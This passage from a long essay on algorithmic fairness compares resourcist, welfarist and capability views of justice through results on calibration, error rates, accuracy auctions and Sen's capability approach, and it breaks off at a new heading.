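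FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. If the score were redesigned to give group B the same error rates as group A, about 50 people in group B would be rated high risk, and only half of them would reoffend, compared with 70 percent of those rated high risk in group A.

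Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove a similar result for scores that can take any value. They ask for calibration within groups, and also for people who reoffend to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who don't to have the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

This rearranges to p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y. If x is less than 1, only one value of p satisfies the equation, so the two groups must have the same base rate. If x is 1, y must be 0, so the score predicts everyone perfectly. In every other case at least one of the conditions fails, whether the scores come from an algorithm or a judge. Scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

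The theorem doesn't settle which condition to give up. A defender of calibration can argue that error rates depend on who else is in a group. Suppose 100 people who will certainly not reoffend joined group A, and the score correctly gave each of them a risk of zero. The group's false positive rate would fall from 36 to 12 percent, even though the court treated everyone else as before. That would not seem to make the court any fairer to the 18 people wrongly rated as high risk.

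But those 18 people are still harmed, and group A has more of them. Chouldechova shows that if high-risk defendants get longer sentences, the groups' average sentences differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in error rates. If a high-risk rating adds 100 days, people in group A who would not reoffend spend about 27 more days in jail on average than those in group B, and calibration does not justify that difference.

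Requiring equal error rates across groups can make decisions less accurate overall. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe two equally large groups of patients, where most people in one group need a treatment and most in the other do not. Suppose the shares who need it are 75 and 25 percent, and a doctor knows only which group each patient belongs to. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is the right decision for 75 percent of each group. Equalized odds, which requires equal error rates, would force the doctor to treat both groups at the same rate, and only half of all patients would then get the right decision.

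Liang and Lu prove that no rule that maximises accuracy under a constraint of this kind matches a social welfare rule in every population. The two can still agree in particular cases. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) find in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* that one well-known social welfare function supports demographic parity or equalized odds under certain conditions, but often requires departing from these criteria.

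### Accuracy as something to share out

People who dictate messages value a speech recogniser mostly for its accuracy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which leading systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Although they reject equal error rates for diabetes screening, they consider error rates a useful check here because there is no reason to expect one group's speech to be much harder to transcribe.

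*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general argument for equal accuracy. People may deserve or need different amounts of help, but they are all equally entitled to have their case judged correctly. A jobseeker who needs a training course and one who does not should face the same risk that the employment office misjudges whether they need it.

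The drawback of strict equality is that a company could achieve it by making its product worse for the people it serves best. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed improving accuracy for the worst-served group instead. They treated accuracy as a resource and applied Rawls's difference principle to it. This rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum.

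Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. A small group has little effect on the average, so the model can serve it badly. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this can get worse over time. Users who get poor predictions leave, so the company has less data from people like them, and the next version of the model serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups began equal in size and equally well served, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training almost nobody from one group was left.

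Companies often don't know which groups their users belong to, so they cannot measure each group's loss. The method needs only a guess at how small a group might be. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose a company has 1,000 users and wants to protect any group of at least 100. No such group can have an average loss higher than the average of the 100 largest losses. Reducing that average therefore limits how badly any such group can fare.

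Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version, called distributionally robust optimisation. They set a cutoff, ignore every loss below it, then subtract the cutoff from each remaining loss and square the result. With a cutoff of 0.4, a loss of 0.3 counts as 0, a loss of 0.5 as 0.01 and a loss of 0.9 as 0.25. The training therefore concentrates on the people with the worst predictions, whoever they are.

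The researchers tested the method on text completion, using simple models that predicted each word from the one before. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English, mixed in different proportions. About 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of a model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how many users would stay over time. For the minority dialect, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

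This is modest evidence, because the workers were copying other people's tweets and nobody observed whether they would really have stayed. Under the new method, workers with minority-dialect tweets ended up more satisfied than those with majority-dialect tweets, apparently because they valued help with slang more than help with common words. This counts against accuracy as a measure, even for a product whose whole purpose is to predict words, because a loss that treats all words alike doesn't measure that difference.

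Hashimoto and colleagues called their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Mislabelled data can also look like a badly served minority, which leads the model to prioritise fitting the errors. *Alpha and Prejudice* continues the search for ways to help the worst-served users without knowing their group. This approach changes the rule for distributing accuracy but still uses accuracy to measure fairness, which is why Lundgard objects to it.

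### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Making an algorithm's accuracy more equal across groups sometimes lowers that accuracy. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2022) ask when this happens. They compare algorithms by their error in each of two groups. One algorithm beats another if it has smaller errors for both groups and a smaller gap between them. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of algorithms that no other algorithm beats.

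Suppose a hospital keeps better records for rich patients than for poor ones and can choose between two algorithms.

| | Error for poor patients | Error for rich patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Algorithm 2 | 21% | 19% | 2 points |

Algorithm 1 is better for both groups, so someone who wants to reduce total errors would choose it. So would a follower of Rawls, who looks only at the higher of the two error rates. Only someone who cares a great deal about the gap between the two rates would choose algorithm 2. Liang and colleagues note that the Rawlsian aim matches that of group distributionally robust optimisation, a 2020 method that minimises the error of the worst-served group when the developers know the groups.

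The available information determines whether anyone could have a reason to choose an algorithm like the second. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if the best algorithm for each group is more accurate for that group than for the other. With balanced inputs, no preference about fairness can justify an algorithm that is less accurate for both groups. The inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other, as can happen when a hospital has poorer records for some patients. The frontier then includes algorithms that increase the error for both groups but narrow the gap between them.

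If the algorithm can also use group membership, every point on the frontier gives the disadvantaged group the lowest error it can have. The only way to narrow the gap in error is then to make predictions worse for the other group. This is a strong argument for letting algorithms use group membership, because it holds however much weight someone puts on equality.

The result also bears on whether colleges should drop standardised tests. Liang and colleagues consider a policymaker who controls which information a college may use but not what the college does with it. If the college can take group membership into account, banning test scores outright leaves the policymaker worse off, even if the tests are biased, as long as they contain some useful information. If the college cannot, a ban may make sense for some policymakers. The second case applies to California's public universities, because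 Proposition 209 of 1996 forbids them to give preference by race or sex.

The framework measures errors by a loss that the user can define as inaccuracy or as harm, and its results hold either way. A hospital could therefore count a missed cancer as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary scan. But someone would have to decide how bad each mistake is for a patient, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

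### Deserving help and needing it

Kuppler and colleagues object that common fairness metrics make sense only when people should get what they deserve. They imagine an employment office that offers training to jobseekers whom a model predicts will remain unemployed. Because employers discriminate, women are more likely than men to remain out of work. Demographic parity would require the model to predict unemployment equally often for women and men, so women would get no more training than men despite needing it more.

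Ignoring sex in this way may be reasonable when the office is rewarding people, since nobody deserves more or less for being a woman. It makes little sense when the aim is to help the worst off or to bring everyone up to a decent minimum, because the office then needs to know who is likely to struggle, including those who struggle because of discrimination.

This is an objection to parity. Kuppler and colleagues draw a conclusion much like Beigang's. They want predictions that describe the world as it is, including its injustices, and a separate rule that uses those predictions to make the world fairer. They think choosing that rule involves most of the moral judgment.

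Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, object that leading definitions of fairness legitimise inequalities justified by "merit". The same objection applies to accuracy when people use it as the only test of fairness. A bank with a perfect model would make no errors, so its error rates would be equal across groups and its scores calibrated. It would still refuse everyone who could not repay, some of whom might need the money most.

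## The case for measuring welfare itself

Welfarists want to measure how well people's lives go, because they think income and accuracy matter only when they affect people's lives. They would see no value in a pay rise that changed nothing in anyone's life, or in a more accurate forecast that nobody used or cared about.

Resourcists agree that money is a means, but they measure only means because people disagree about ends. Welfarists answer that nobody can tell how much of a resource someone needs without some idea of what it does for them. Even Dworkin's insurance scheme relies on such an idea, because people decide how much to insure against a condition by thinking about how bad it would be.

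The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) says every plausible ethical view gives welfare some weight. Strict welfarism makes the stronger claim that welfare is the only value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it. Someone who also values liberty or honesty for its own sake can reject strict welfarism and still think welfare is the right thing to measure when comparing how well off people are.

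### What welfare might be

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the standard classification of theories of well-being, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the one that would make them happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that would best fulfil their desires over their whole life. On objective list theories, certain things, which might include knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

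Social scientists often use life satisfaction instead, which is a person's own judgement of how their life is going. Some philosophers think this is really a desire theory of welfare, in which the desire is about one's life as a whole.

Suppose a junior doctor has wanted to practise medicine since she was twelve. She is exhausted and often miserable at work, but rates her life 8 out of 10. A hedonist would say she is doing badly, at least for now. A desire theorist would say she is doing well, because she has what she most wanted. Someone who measured life satisfaction would also say she is doing well, because of her rating.

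Researchers collect different data for each theory. To measure pleasure, they can message people at random moments and ask how they feel. To measure preference satisfaction, economists look at what people choose or would pay for, and can express the result as equivalent income. To measure life satisfaction, researchers ask people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. For an objective list theory, they would check whether people have the things on the list.

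### Expensive tastes

Dworkin used the example of Louis to object to equalising welfare. Louis is as well off as everyone else until he deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and vintage claret, which leaves him less satisfied on the same income. A government that wanted everyone to have equal welfare would have to take money from other people to pay for his new tastes.

One reply, which the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed in different ways, is to compensate people only for disadvantages they could not have avoided. Louis chose his taste, so he has no claim, but someone who finds ordinary tap water revolting through no fault of their own might have one. The government would then have to find out how people acquired their tastes, which is harder than finding out what the tastes are.

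Welfarists can also blame the rule for distributing resources rather than the measure of welfare. Louis may really be less well off than before, and a survey that recorded this would be correct, but that doesn't mean anyone owes him claret. A government maximizing total welfare would usually spend the money on someone who benefits more from it. But as Sen pointed out, the same rule can give less to a disabled person who benefits less from each pound, so welfarists who use it to answer the case of Louis need another way to protect her.

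### Adaptive preferences

People who have little sometimes come to want less. The social theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen worried especially about people in lasting poverty, who may take pleasure in small things because hoping for more would be painful. If a woman whose family kept her out of school says she is content and never wanted an education, a satisfaction survey will not record what she lost.

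Hedonists can reply that low expectations may affect her survey answers more than her daily experience. She may still be tired, frightened or in pain, and questions about how she feels at particular moments might reveal this. Desire theorists can count only the preferences she would have if she knew the alternatives and nobody were pressing her to accept her situation, though nobody can observe those preferences. On an objective list theory, she has missed something valuable whatever she says.

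People can adapt to hardship without misjudging their own welfare. Someone who loses the use of their legs may take up new work and interests and come to enjoy life as much as before. Researchers who overruled that person's account would be mistaken and disrespectful. Knowing whether people keep a preference after trying the alternative would help distinguish such cases from distorted preferences, but many people never get to try it.

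Hedonists and desire theorists can therefore explain many of these cases. But a government that used satisfaction scores to decide who gets help would still give the least to the people most resigned to hardship.

### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, but that satisfying those preferences is not what makes them well off. People prefer some things because of false beliefs. For example, a patient who wants a useless supplement gains nothing by getting it. People also want things for reasons other than their own benefit. In an example of Parfit's, someone meets a sick stranger, hopes the stranger will recover, and never hears of them again. The stranger's recovery would fulfil this desire but make no difference to the life of the person who had it.

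On Hausman's view, preferences are good evidence of welfare when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and are good judges of what will benefit them. All three conditions hold for someone buying their tenth pair of running shoes, but they may not for a 22-year-old choosing a pension.

Defenders of the preference theory can refine it so that only informed preferences about one's own life count. This handles the examples of the supplement and the stranger. But the refined preferences no longer show up directly in what people buy, so an economist who studies purchases is again using them only as evidence of welfare. The refinement also raises the question of why information matters so much. A natural answer is that it helps people see what is good for them, which is close to Hausman's view.

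If preferences are only evidence of welfare, an economist seems to need a theory of welfare to know when the evidence is good. Hausman thinks common knowledge is often enough, since nobody needs a theory to see that being cured of a painful illness makes people better off. But common knowledge helps less with choices such as whether to move away from one's family for a better job.

Hausman's argument seems right, and it applies to equivalent income as well as to willingness to pay. Both are better proxies for welfare when people understand their options.

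### Whether answers on a scale can be compared

Researchers can ask people how happy they are instead of inferring it from their choices, but they still have to compare the answers. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that happiness surveys almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another town half the people are "not too happy" and half are "very happy". If the three answers score 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. Scoring "very happy" as 4 raises the second town's average to 2.5, above the first town's, while scoring it as 2.5 lowers the average to 1.75, below the first town's. All three scorings put the answers in the right order, and nothing in the survey shows which is correct.

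Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve and estimating each group's mean and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that changing the happiness scale can still reverse the ranking unless the two groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so group A looks happier. If each person's happiness, x, is replaced with exp(x), everyone stays in the same order, but the differences at the top become larger. Each group's new mean is exp(mean + variance/2), which is 4.5 for group A and 6.9 for group B, so group B now looks happier.

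In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang applied this to well-known findings. The choice between these two shapes determined whether men appeared to have become happier relative to women, and whether an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods seemed to make them happier. In the published version, they examined nine areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions under which the answers alone could determine the ranking.

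Defenders of the scales reply that the steps only need to be close enough to equal that treating them as equal makes no practical difference. With exp(x), each unit of happiness counts 2.7 times as much as the one below it, which may be more than anyone believes. In the example above, the ranking reverses once each unit counts about 38 percent more than the one below, so the result is fragile. But if group A's average were 1.8 instead of 1, group B would come out ahead only if each unit counted about five times as much as the one below. Researchers could report this threshold with their findings so that readers could judge whether the units might plausibly differ that much.

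There is also some reason to expect survey respondents to treat the steps on a scale from 0 to 10 as roughly equal, since they want others to understand their answers and this is the obvious way to achieve that. But this argument is about what sensible respondents would do, and it needs testing against what respondents actually do.

People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another person's 8. These differences largely cancel out in the averages of a big survey if they are unrelated to the groups being compared, but not if, say, people in one country are reluctant to give high scores.

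Bond and Lang would rather use other indicators. Lang's suggestions for going beyond GDP include suicide, how long people live, how often they are ill, and damage to the environment (Medical Xpress, 2019). Bond adds that several measures are better than one, although people find a single score "really seductive". These figures are easier to verify than happiness, but they are proxies too. A suicide rate, for example, is little help in distinguishing a tolerable life from a good one.

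### Making self-reports a better proxy

Self-reports are also a proxy, and how close they come to welfare itself depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is life satisfaction, people who answer a survey question about it are reporting their welfare directly, and errors come mainly from carelessness, mood or a wish to please. If welfare is pleasure, people who rate their whole lives must rely on memory, and they may forget most of the hours the rating is supposed to cover. On an objective list theory, satisfaction is at most one of several things that make up welfare.

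Researchers can improve welfare surveys in several ways. They can define 0 and 10, so that respondents don't each supply their own idea of a perfect life. They can follow the same people over time, which removes differences in how individuals use the scale, as long as each person keeps using it the same way. They can ask everyone to rate the same imaginary lives. If one respondent gives an imaginary nurse a 6 and another gives her an 8, researchers can adjust the ratings the two give their own lives. They can also add questions about pain, sleep and fear, which would help measure the welfare of people who have learned to expect little.

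A self-report is harder to check than a payslip, but it can capture the pain of an illness, which an income figure leaves out.

### Accuracy as a measure of welfare

Computer scientists who train a model to be as accurate as possible usually don't think of themselves as choosing a theory of welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that they are choosing one implicitly. They start from a common social welfare function, the average of everyone's utility after giving each person a weight:

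W = (1/n) × (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ)

Suppose that a person's utility is 1 if the prediction about them is right and 0 if it is wrong, and that every weight is 1. The sum in the brackets is then the number of correct predictions, and dividing it by n gives accuracy. Maximising accuracy therefore maximises welfare if everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and everyone counts equally.

The second assumption is a familiar moral view, but the first is a claim about people's lives and is often false. Rosenfeld and Xu replace the first assumption by giving each person a value, v, for a correct prediction. Welfare is then the average across everyone, counting v for each person whose prediction is correct and zero for the rest.

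Suppose an app predicts from a photograph whether a dish contains nuts. Nine of its ten users dislike nuts, and each gains 1 unit of welfare from a correct prediction. The tenth is allergic and gains 20. The company can choose between two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for users who gain 1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Correct for the user who gains 20 | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
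| Total gain | 9 | 26 |

Model 1 is more accurate, but model 2 does almost three times as much good. No model available to the company predicts correctly for everyone, so choosing a model means choosing who gets correct predictions. This is why Rosenfeld and Xu call accuracy a scarce resource.

The total is only one way to combine the gains. Rosenfeld and Xu also list formulas that penalise inequality, such as the average gain minus some multiple of the variance. In the example, model 1 wins under this formula once the multiple exceeds about 0.05, because the allergic user's gain of 20 counts as a large inequality. That seems backwards, since a correct prediction only lets the allergic user eat as safely as everyone else. Anyone who cares about inequality needs to know how well off people are overall, as well as what they gain from a prediction.

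### Why users would exaggerate, and how an auction responds

The company cannot see how much each user gains. If it asked, users would have reason to exaggerate, because a higher number makes the company try harder to get their prediction right. Suppose 20 is the highest number the app accepts and all ten users enter it. Model 1 then has a reported total of 180 and model 2 has 140, so the company picks model 1, just as it would have without asking.

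Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, propose making exaggeration costly. The people in the training data bid for correct predictions, and the company trains the model with their bids as weights. Anyone whose prediction is correct then pays the smallest bid that would still have made it correct, and everyone else pays nothing.

In the nut example, everyone bids honestly, and the company picks the model with the higher total of bids for correct predictions. The bids for model 1 total 9, and those for model 2 total 6 plus the allergic user's bid. The allergic user needs to bid just over 3 to get model 2, and pays about 3 for something worth 20. Bidding 100 would not change the outcome or the price. If a correct prediction were worth only 2 to this user, exaggerating could win the auction, but they would pay 3 for it. The six other users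 with correct predictions pay nothing, because the company would have chosen model 2 even if any one of them had bid zero.

Only people in the training data pay, so everyone who uses the model afterwards benefits for free. Sadi and colleagues also prove that for many common linear methods, which classify people by a weighted sum of their characteristics, the expected total of the payments stays below a fixed limit however many people are in the training data. People pay only if their own bid decides whether their prediction is right, which happens only close to the boundary between the two predictions. With more data, each person has less influence on the boundary. The zone in which a bid can matter shrinks about as fast as the number of people grows, so the number of people in it stays roughly constant. But for a method that classifies each person by their nearest neighbours in the data,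 total payments can grow in proportion to the number of people.

The researchers tested the method by predicting people's income from American census data. Nobody knew what a correct prediction was worth to these people, so the researchers made up the values. With values based on working hours, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5 percent. With a much higher value for one of the two income groups, it raised welfare by up to 23 percent and lowered accuracy by up to 21 percent. At most 20 people had to pay. These figures show how the method behaves, but not how much real people would gain from it.

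A bid in pounds also depends on how much money the bidder has. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some users could not afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them, and that the people who pay may disproportionately belong to one social group. In the nut example, only the person with the allergy pays, which many people would find unfair. The researchers suggest that the company could subsidise the payments. The subsidy would have to be a fixed sum that didn't depend on the bid, because if the company refunded the payments, users could again exaggerate for free.

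The auction also depends on users knowing what a correct prediction is worth to them. Someone with an allergy probably knows this, but a patient who has never heard of the disease in question does not, and for the reasons Hausman gives, their bid would be poor evidence.

### When more equality helps nobody

Narrowing the gap in outcomes between groups can hurt both groups, so it is not necessarily a safer way to help people than estimating what each of them gains. For example, a lender that approves 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B could narrow the gap by approving 40 percent and 29 percent instead. Its decisions would look fairer, but fewer people in each group would get a loan.

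Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that a standard method of training fair models can produce this kind of result. The method finds the most accurate model whose unfairness, on a chosen measure of the difference between groups, is at most ε. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable prediction, such as loan approval.

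Hu and Chen's proof tracks each applicant's outcome as the limit ε falls. The model's boundary between approval and refusal moves gradually. Until someone crosses it, the model gets worse by the lender's standard and satisfies a stricter definition of fairness, but every applicant gets the same answer as before. At certain values of ε, an applicant does cross, and Hu and Chen work out the conditions under which that person loses an approval while nobody gains one. That person's group is then worse off, the other group is no better off, and the lender has a worse model. At some settings, tightening the limit leaves both groups strictly worse off.

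Someone who always prefers the stricter model therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option, society should too. Hu and Chen found the same pattern in a widely used census dataset, where the welfare of women and men sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the limit became stricter.

The theorem shows that stricter parity can hurt everyone, but not that it usually does. Its measure of welfare is also crude because it counts a loan to someone who will default as a benefit.

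A welfare function can avoid this kind of mistake. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, compare a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model is more equal, but four of the five people do better under the second and the other loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues ask which model a cautious person would choose without knowing which of the five they would be. Their formula raises each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging, so that gains count for more when they go to people who have less. With a power of 0.5, the second model scores 0.996 and the first 0.894. Someone who strictly puts the worst-off person first would still choose the first model, because its lowest benefit is 0.02 higher.

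### When people gain from mistakes

The users of the nut app all want correct predictions, but a college applicant with a weak record would prefer that the college mistake them for a strong one. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) work out what this means for the link between accuracy and welfare by asking how much a person gains or loses from each kind of mistake, compared with a correct decision.

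If both kinds of mistake hurt a person equally, their expected welfare rises with accuracy, as it might for a patient who dreads unnecessary surgery as much as a missed illness. If the person gains equally from both kinds, their welfare falls as accuracy rises. Patty and Penn mention military conflict, in which someone may want an opponent to misread what they are doing. If one kind of mistake helps the person and the other hurts them just as much, accuracy alone doesn't determine their welfare. For example, two admissions models might each be wrong for 10 percent of applicants, one making only mistaken offers and the other only mistaken rejections. If a mistaken offer raises an applicant's welfare by 1 and a mistaken rejection lowers it by 1, the first model raises average welfare by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.1.

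This disproves any general claim that accuracy is good for the people a model makes predictions about, but it doesn't show that mistakes are good for society. A mistaken offer takes a place from another applicant, and a court that wrongly rates a dangerous defendant as safe puts other people at risk. A welfarist has to count these people too, which will restore much of the case for accuracy in many decisions.

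### Fairness to applicants and benefits to people

*Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) contrasts the usual approach, which it calls the fairness paradigm, with a welfare paradigm. In one example, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will contribute most to its profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will look after elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, since the algorithm is maximising profit as intended. Under the welfare paradigm, the economist would have asked how promotion affects people's income and status, and given more weight to those who are worse off.

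The two paradigms are based on different quantities. Abebe and Kasy use "merit" for what the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity or reoffending, and "outcome" for what matters to the person affected, such as income or time in jail. Fairness criteria usually compare people of equal merit, so improving a model by those criteria can make outcomes worse.

Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in one group and 80 of the 100 in another would be productive workers, and an employer who cannot tell them apart finds it profitable to hire everyone. By one common definition this is unfair, because only 60 percent of the workers hired from the first group are productive, compared with 80 percent from the second. If the employer then gets a perfect model and hires only the productive applicants, everyone hired from either group is productive, so the decisions are fair by that definition. But the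 other 60 applicants lose the jobs they had.

Abebe and Kasy also estimated how different risk scores would change the time defendants in the COMPAS data spend in jail. In one scenario, they lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' scores by one point. In another, they gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended and the lowest to everyone who didn't.

| | Reoffended, of those scored above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Average days in jail (all) |
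|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 44 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 44 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 57 |

Each row is fairer than the one above by the definition in the first column. But the racial gap in jail time almost doubles between the first row and the second, and both groups spend longer in jail under perfect prediction. About half of defendants score above 4 in every row, so the extra time under perfect prediction comes mainly from giving the maximum score to everyone who will reoffend. A court with a perfect model might well choose shorter sentences. The estimates also assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics but different scores were otherwise alike, which Abebe and Kasy call a strong assumption. Days in jail measure only the defendants' welfare, so the table leaves out anyone they might have harmed.

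Kasy thinks researchers could estimate the effects of many algorithms on welfare. Because they know exactly what information an algorithm used, they can compare people with the same characteristics who got different decisions. This requires some randomness in the decisions, since an algorithm that always treats such people alike leaves no one to compare. Kasy uses "welfare" broadly. It could mean legal rights, resources, opportunities or the lives people actually lead, so a resourcist could accept much of the welfare paradigm and still measure income.

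### Waiting for better predictions, or separating them from policy

Rosenfeld and Xu consider two replies from people who want to keep accuracy as the goal. The first is to wait, because with enough data and better methods, models may become so accurate that it no longer matters who gets the mistakes. Large language models learned a surprising range of skills just by getting better at predicting the next word, so it would be rash to assume accuracy has reached its limits.

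A perfect model would solve the nut problem, since all ten users would get correct predictions and the total gain would be 29. But the college would have the same number of places however well it predicted, and someone would still have to decide who gets them. Rosenfeld and Xu make this point about scarcity in general, though they concede they may turn out to be wrong about waiting.

The second reply is to keep learning and policy separate, as both Beigang and Rambachan et al. recommend. Rosenfeld and Xu call this reasonable but doubt it will be enough. They point out that research on fairness arose because people saw a need to build social aims into training itself.

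Separation works well when a model can give a reliable probability for each person. The nut app could then warn the allergic user at a 1 percent chance of nuts and the others at 50 percent, without retraining. Separation works less well when the model is too simple to fit everyone, because training determines whose predictions will be poor, and no later threshold can restore the lost information. People also respond to the system. If a school offers extra help to students whom a model expects to benefit, some will try to look suitable and others will decline it, so the school has to consider how students will react to the predictions when it sets its policy.

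Rosenfeld and Xu's proposal depends on measuring welfare, which they admit is hard. Most research on the subject combines real data with simulated behaviour, so there is little evidence yet of how training a model to promote people's welfare affects them.

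## The case for measuring what people are able to do and be

Capability theorists think resourcists and welfarists both measure the wrong thing. The income and rights that resourcists measure are useful only for what people can do with them, and the satisfaction that welfarists measure depends partly on temperament and on how much people have learned to expect. Sen proposed in 1979 that a theory of equality should instead measure the life people are able to lead, including whether they can get about, eat properly, find work and see their friends.

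### Sen's argument

Sen compares how rival theories treat a disabled person. Maximising total utility may give this person less income than others, while prioritising whoever has the lowest utility gives the disabled person more. Rawls's difference principle gives them nothing extra for their disability, because it counts only primary goods.

Sen then supposes that the same person is cheerful, perhaps by temperament, because they expect little, or because their religion promises a reward in the next life. Their utility is now as high as anyone's, so even the rule that favours the lowest utility does little for them, although they still cannot get about. Sen reasons that if they have a claim to help, it must rest on what Sen calls a basic capability, here the ability to move about, because it cannot rest on low utility, on how much utility an extra pound would produce, or on a lack of primary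 goods. Other basic capabilities include being able to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothes and shelter, and to take part in the life of the community.

A strict hedonist could deny that the cheerful person has any claim to the money, since it would do more for someone unhappy. That view is consistent, but it means a council could leave a bus without a ramp because the wheelchair users on its route are cheerful.

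Rawls at first put disability aside because he thought hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends beyond a few hard cases, since people's needs vary with their health, the climate, where they live, their working conditions and even their body size, which affects how much food and cloth they need. Sen says an index of primary goods might be quite a good measure of advantage if everyone were much alike, but because people differ, equal goods can leave them with very unequal lives.

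Sen calls it "fetishism" to measure advantage by the goods people have, because this treats goods as advantage itself, when advantage is a relationship between goods and people. Utility describes such a relationship, but only through people's mental reactions. Sen presents capabilities as an extension of Rawls's thinking, since Rawls justifies primary goods by what they let people do but then counts the goods. For example, he counts the social bases of self-respect instead of self-respect.

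Sen describes basic capabilities as a partial guide to equality, which is itself only part of morality. Because they are only a measure, a government could combine them with different rules, such as equality, priority for the worst off, or the largest total gain. Sen admits that putting several capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that the weights would depend on each society's conventions.

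### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

Sen developed the idea over the next two decades, most influentially in his 1999 book *Development as Freedom*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Its basic terms are functioning and capability. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in a strike or being nourished. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives a standard example of the difference. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, so their functionings are alike, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

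People on equal incomes can also differ in what they are able to do. Ana and Ben live in the same town, earn the same salary, and each have £60 a week to spend on trips into the centre. Ben takes the bus, which costs £4 return. Ana uses a wheelchair and the buses have no ramps, so she pays £30 return for an adapted taxi. Ben can afford 15 trips a week and Ana can afford two. This week neither goes out, Ben because he would rather watch television and Ana because she needs the money for a hospital visit next week. Ben has far more freedom to get about, even though their incomes are equal and both stayed at home.

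Conversion factors are the things that affect how well someone can turn resources into functionings. Ratti and Graves list personal, social and environmental ones. Ana's inability to walk is a personal factor. A restaurant's habit of turning away wheelchair users would be a social factor, and a steep hill outside her house would be an environmental one.

A council that wanted Ana to be able to go out five times a week could give her another £90, or it could put ramps on the buses so that her existing £60 would pay for 15 trips. Neither would help her get into a restaurant that turns her away.

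London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to write the relationship as a formula:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, c their personal characteristics, and s the conditions of their society, including its infrastructure and norms. The function f is the way they choose to use their resources, and b is the resulting combination of functionings. At any moment people can choose f, and can choose x from what they can obtain, but they cannot change c or s. Over a longer period they may change these too, for instance by learning to read or campaigning for ramps. A person's freedom is the set of all the combinations b that they could reach. Income describes only part of x, so it is a good proxy for freedom only among people whose c and s are similar.

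The same is true of technology. Ratti and Graves point out that a bicycle greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has bike paths, but may do nothing for someone in a desert.

### Which capabilities count

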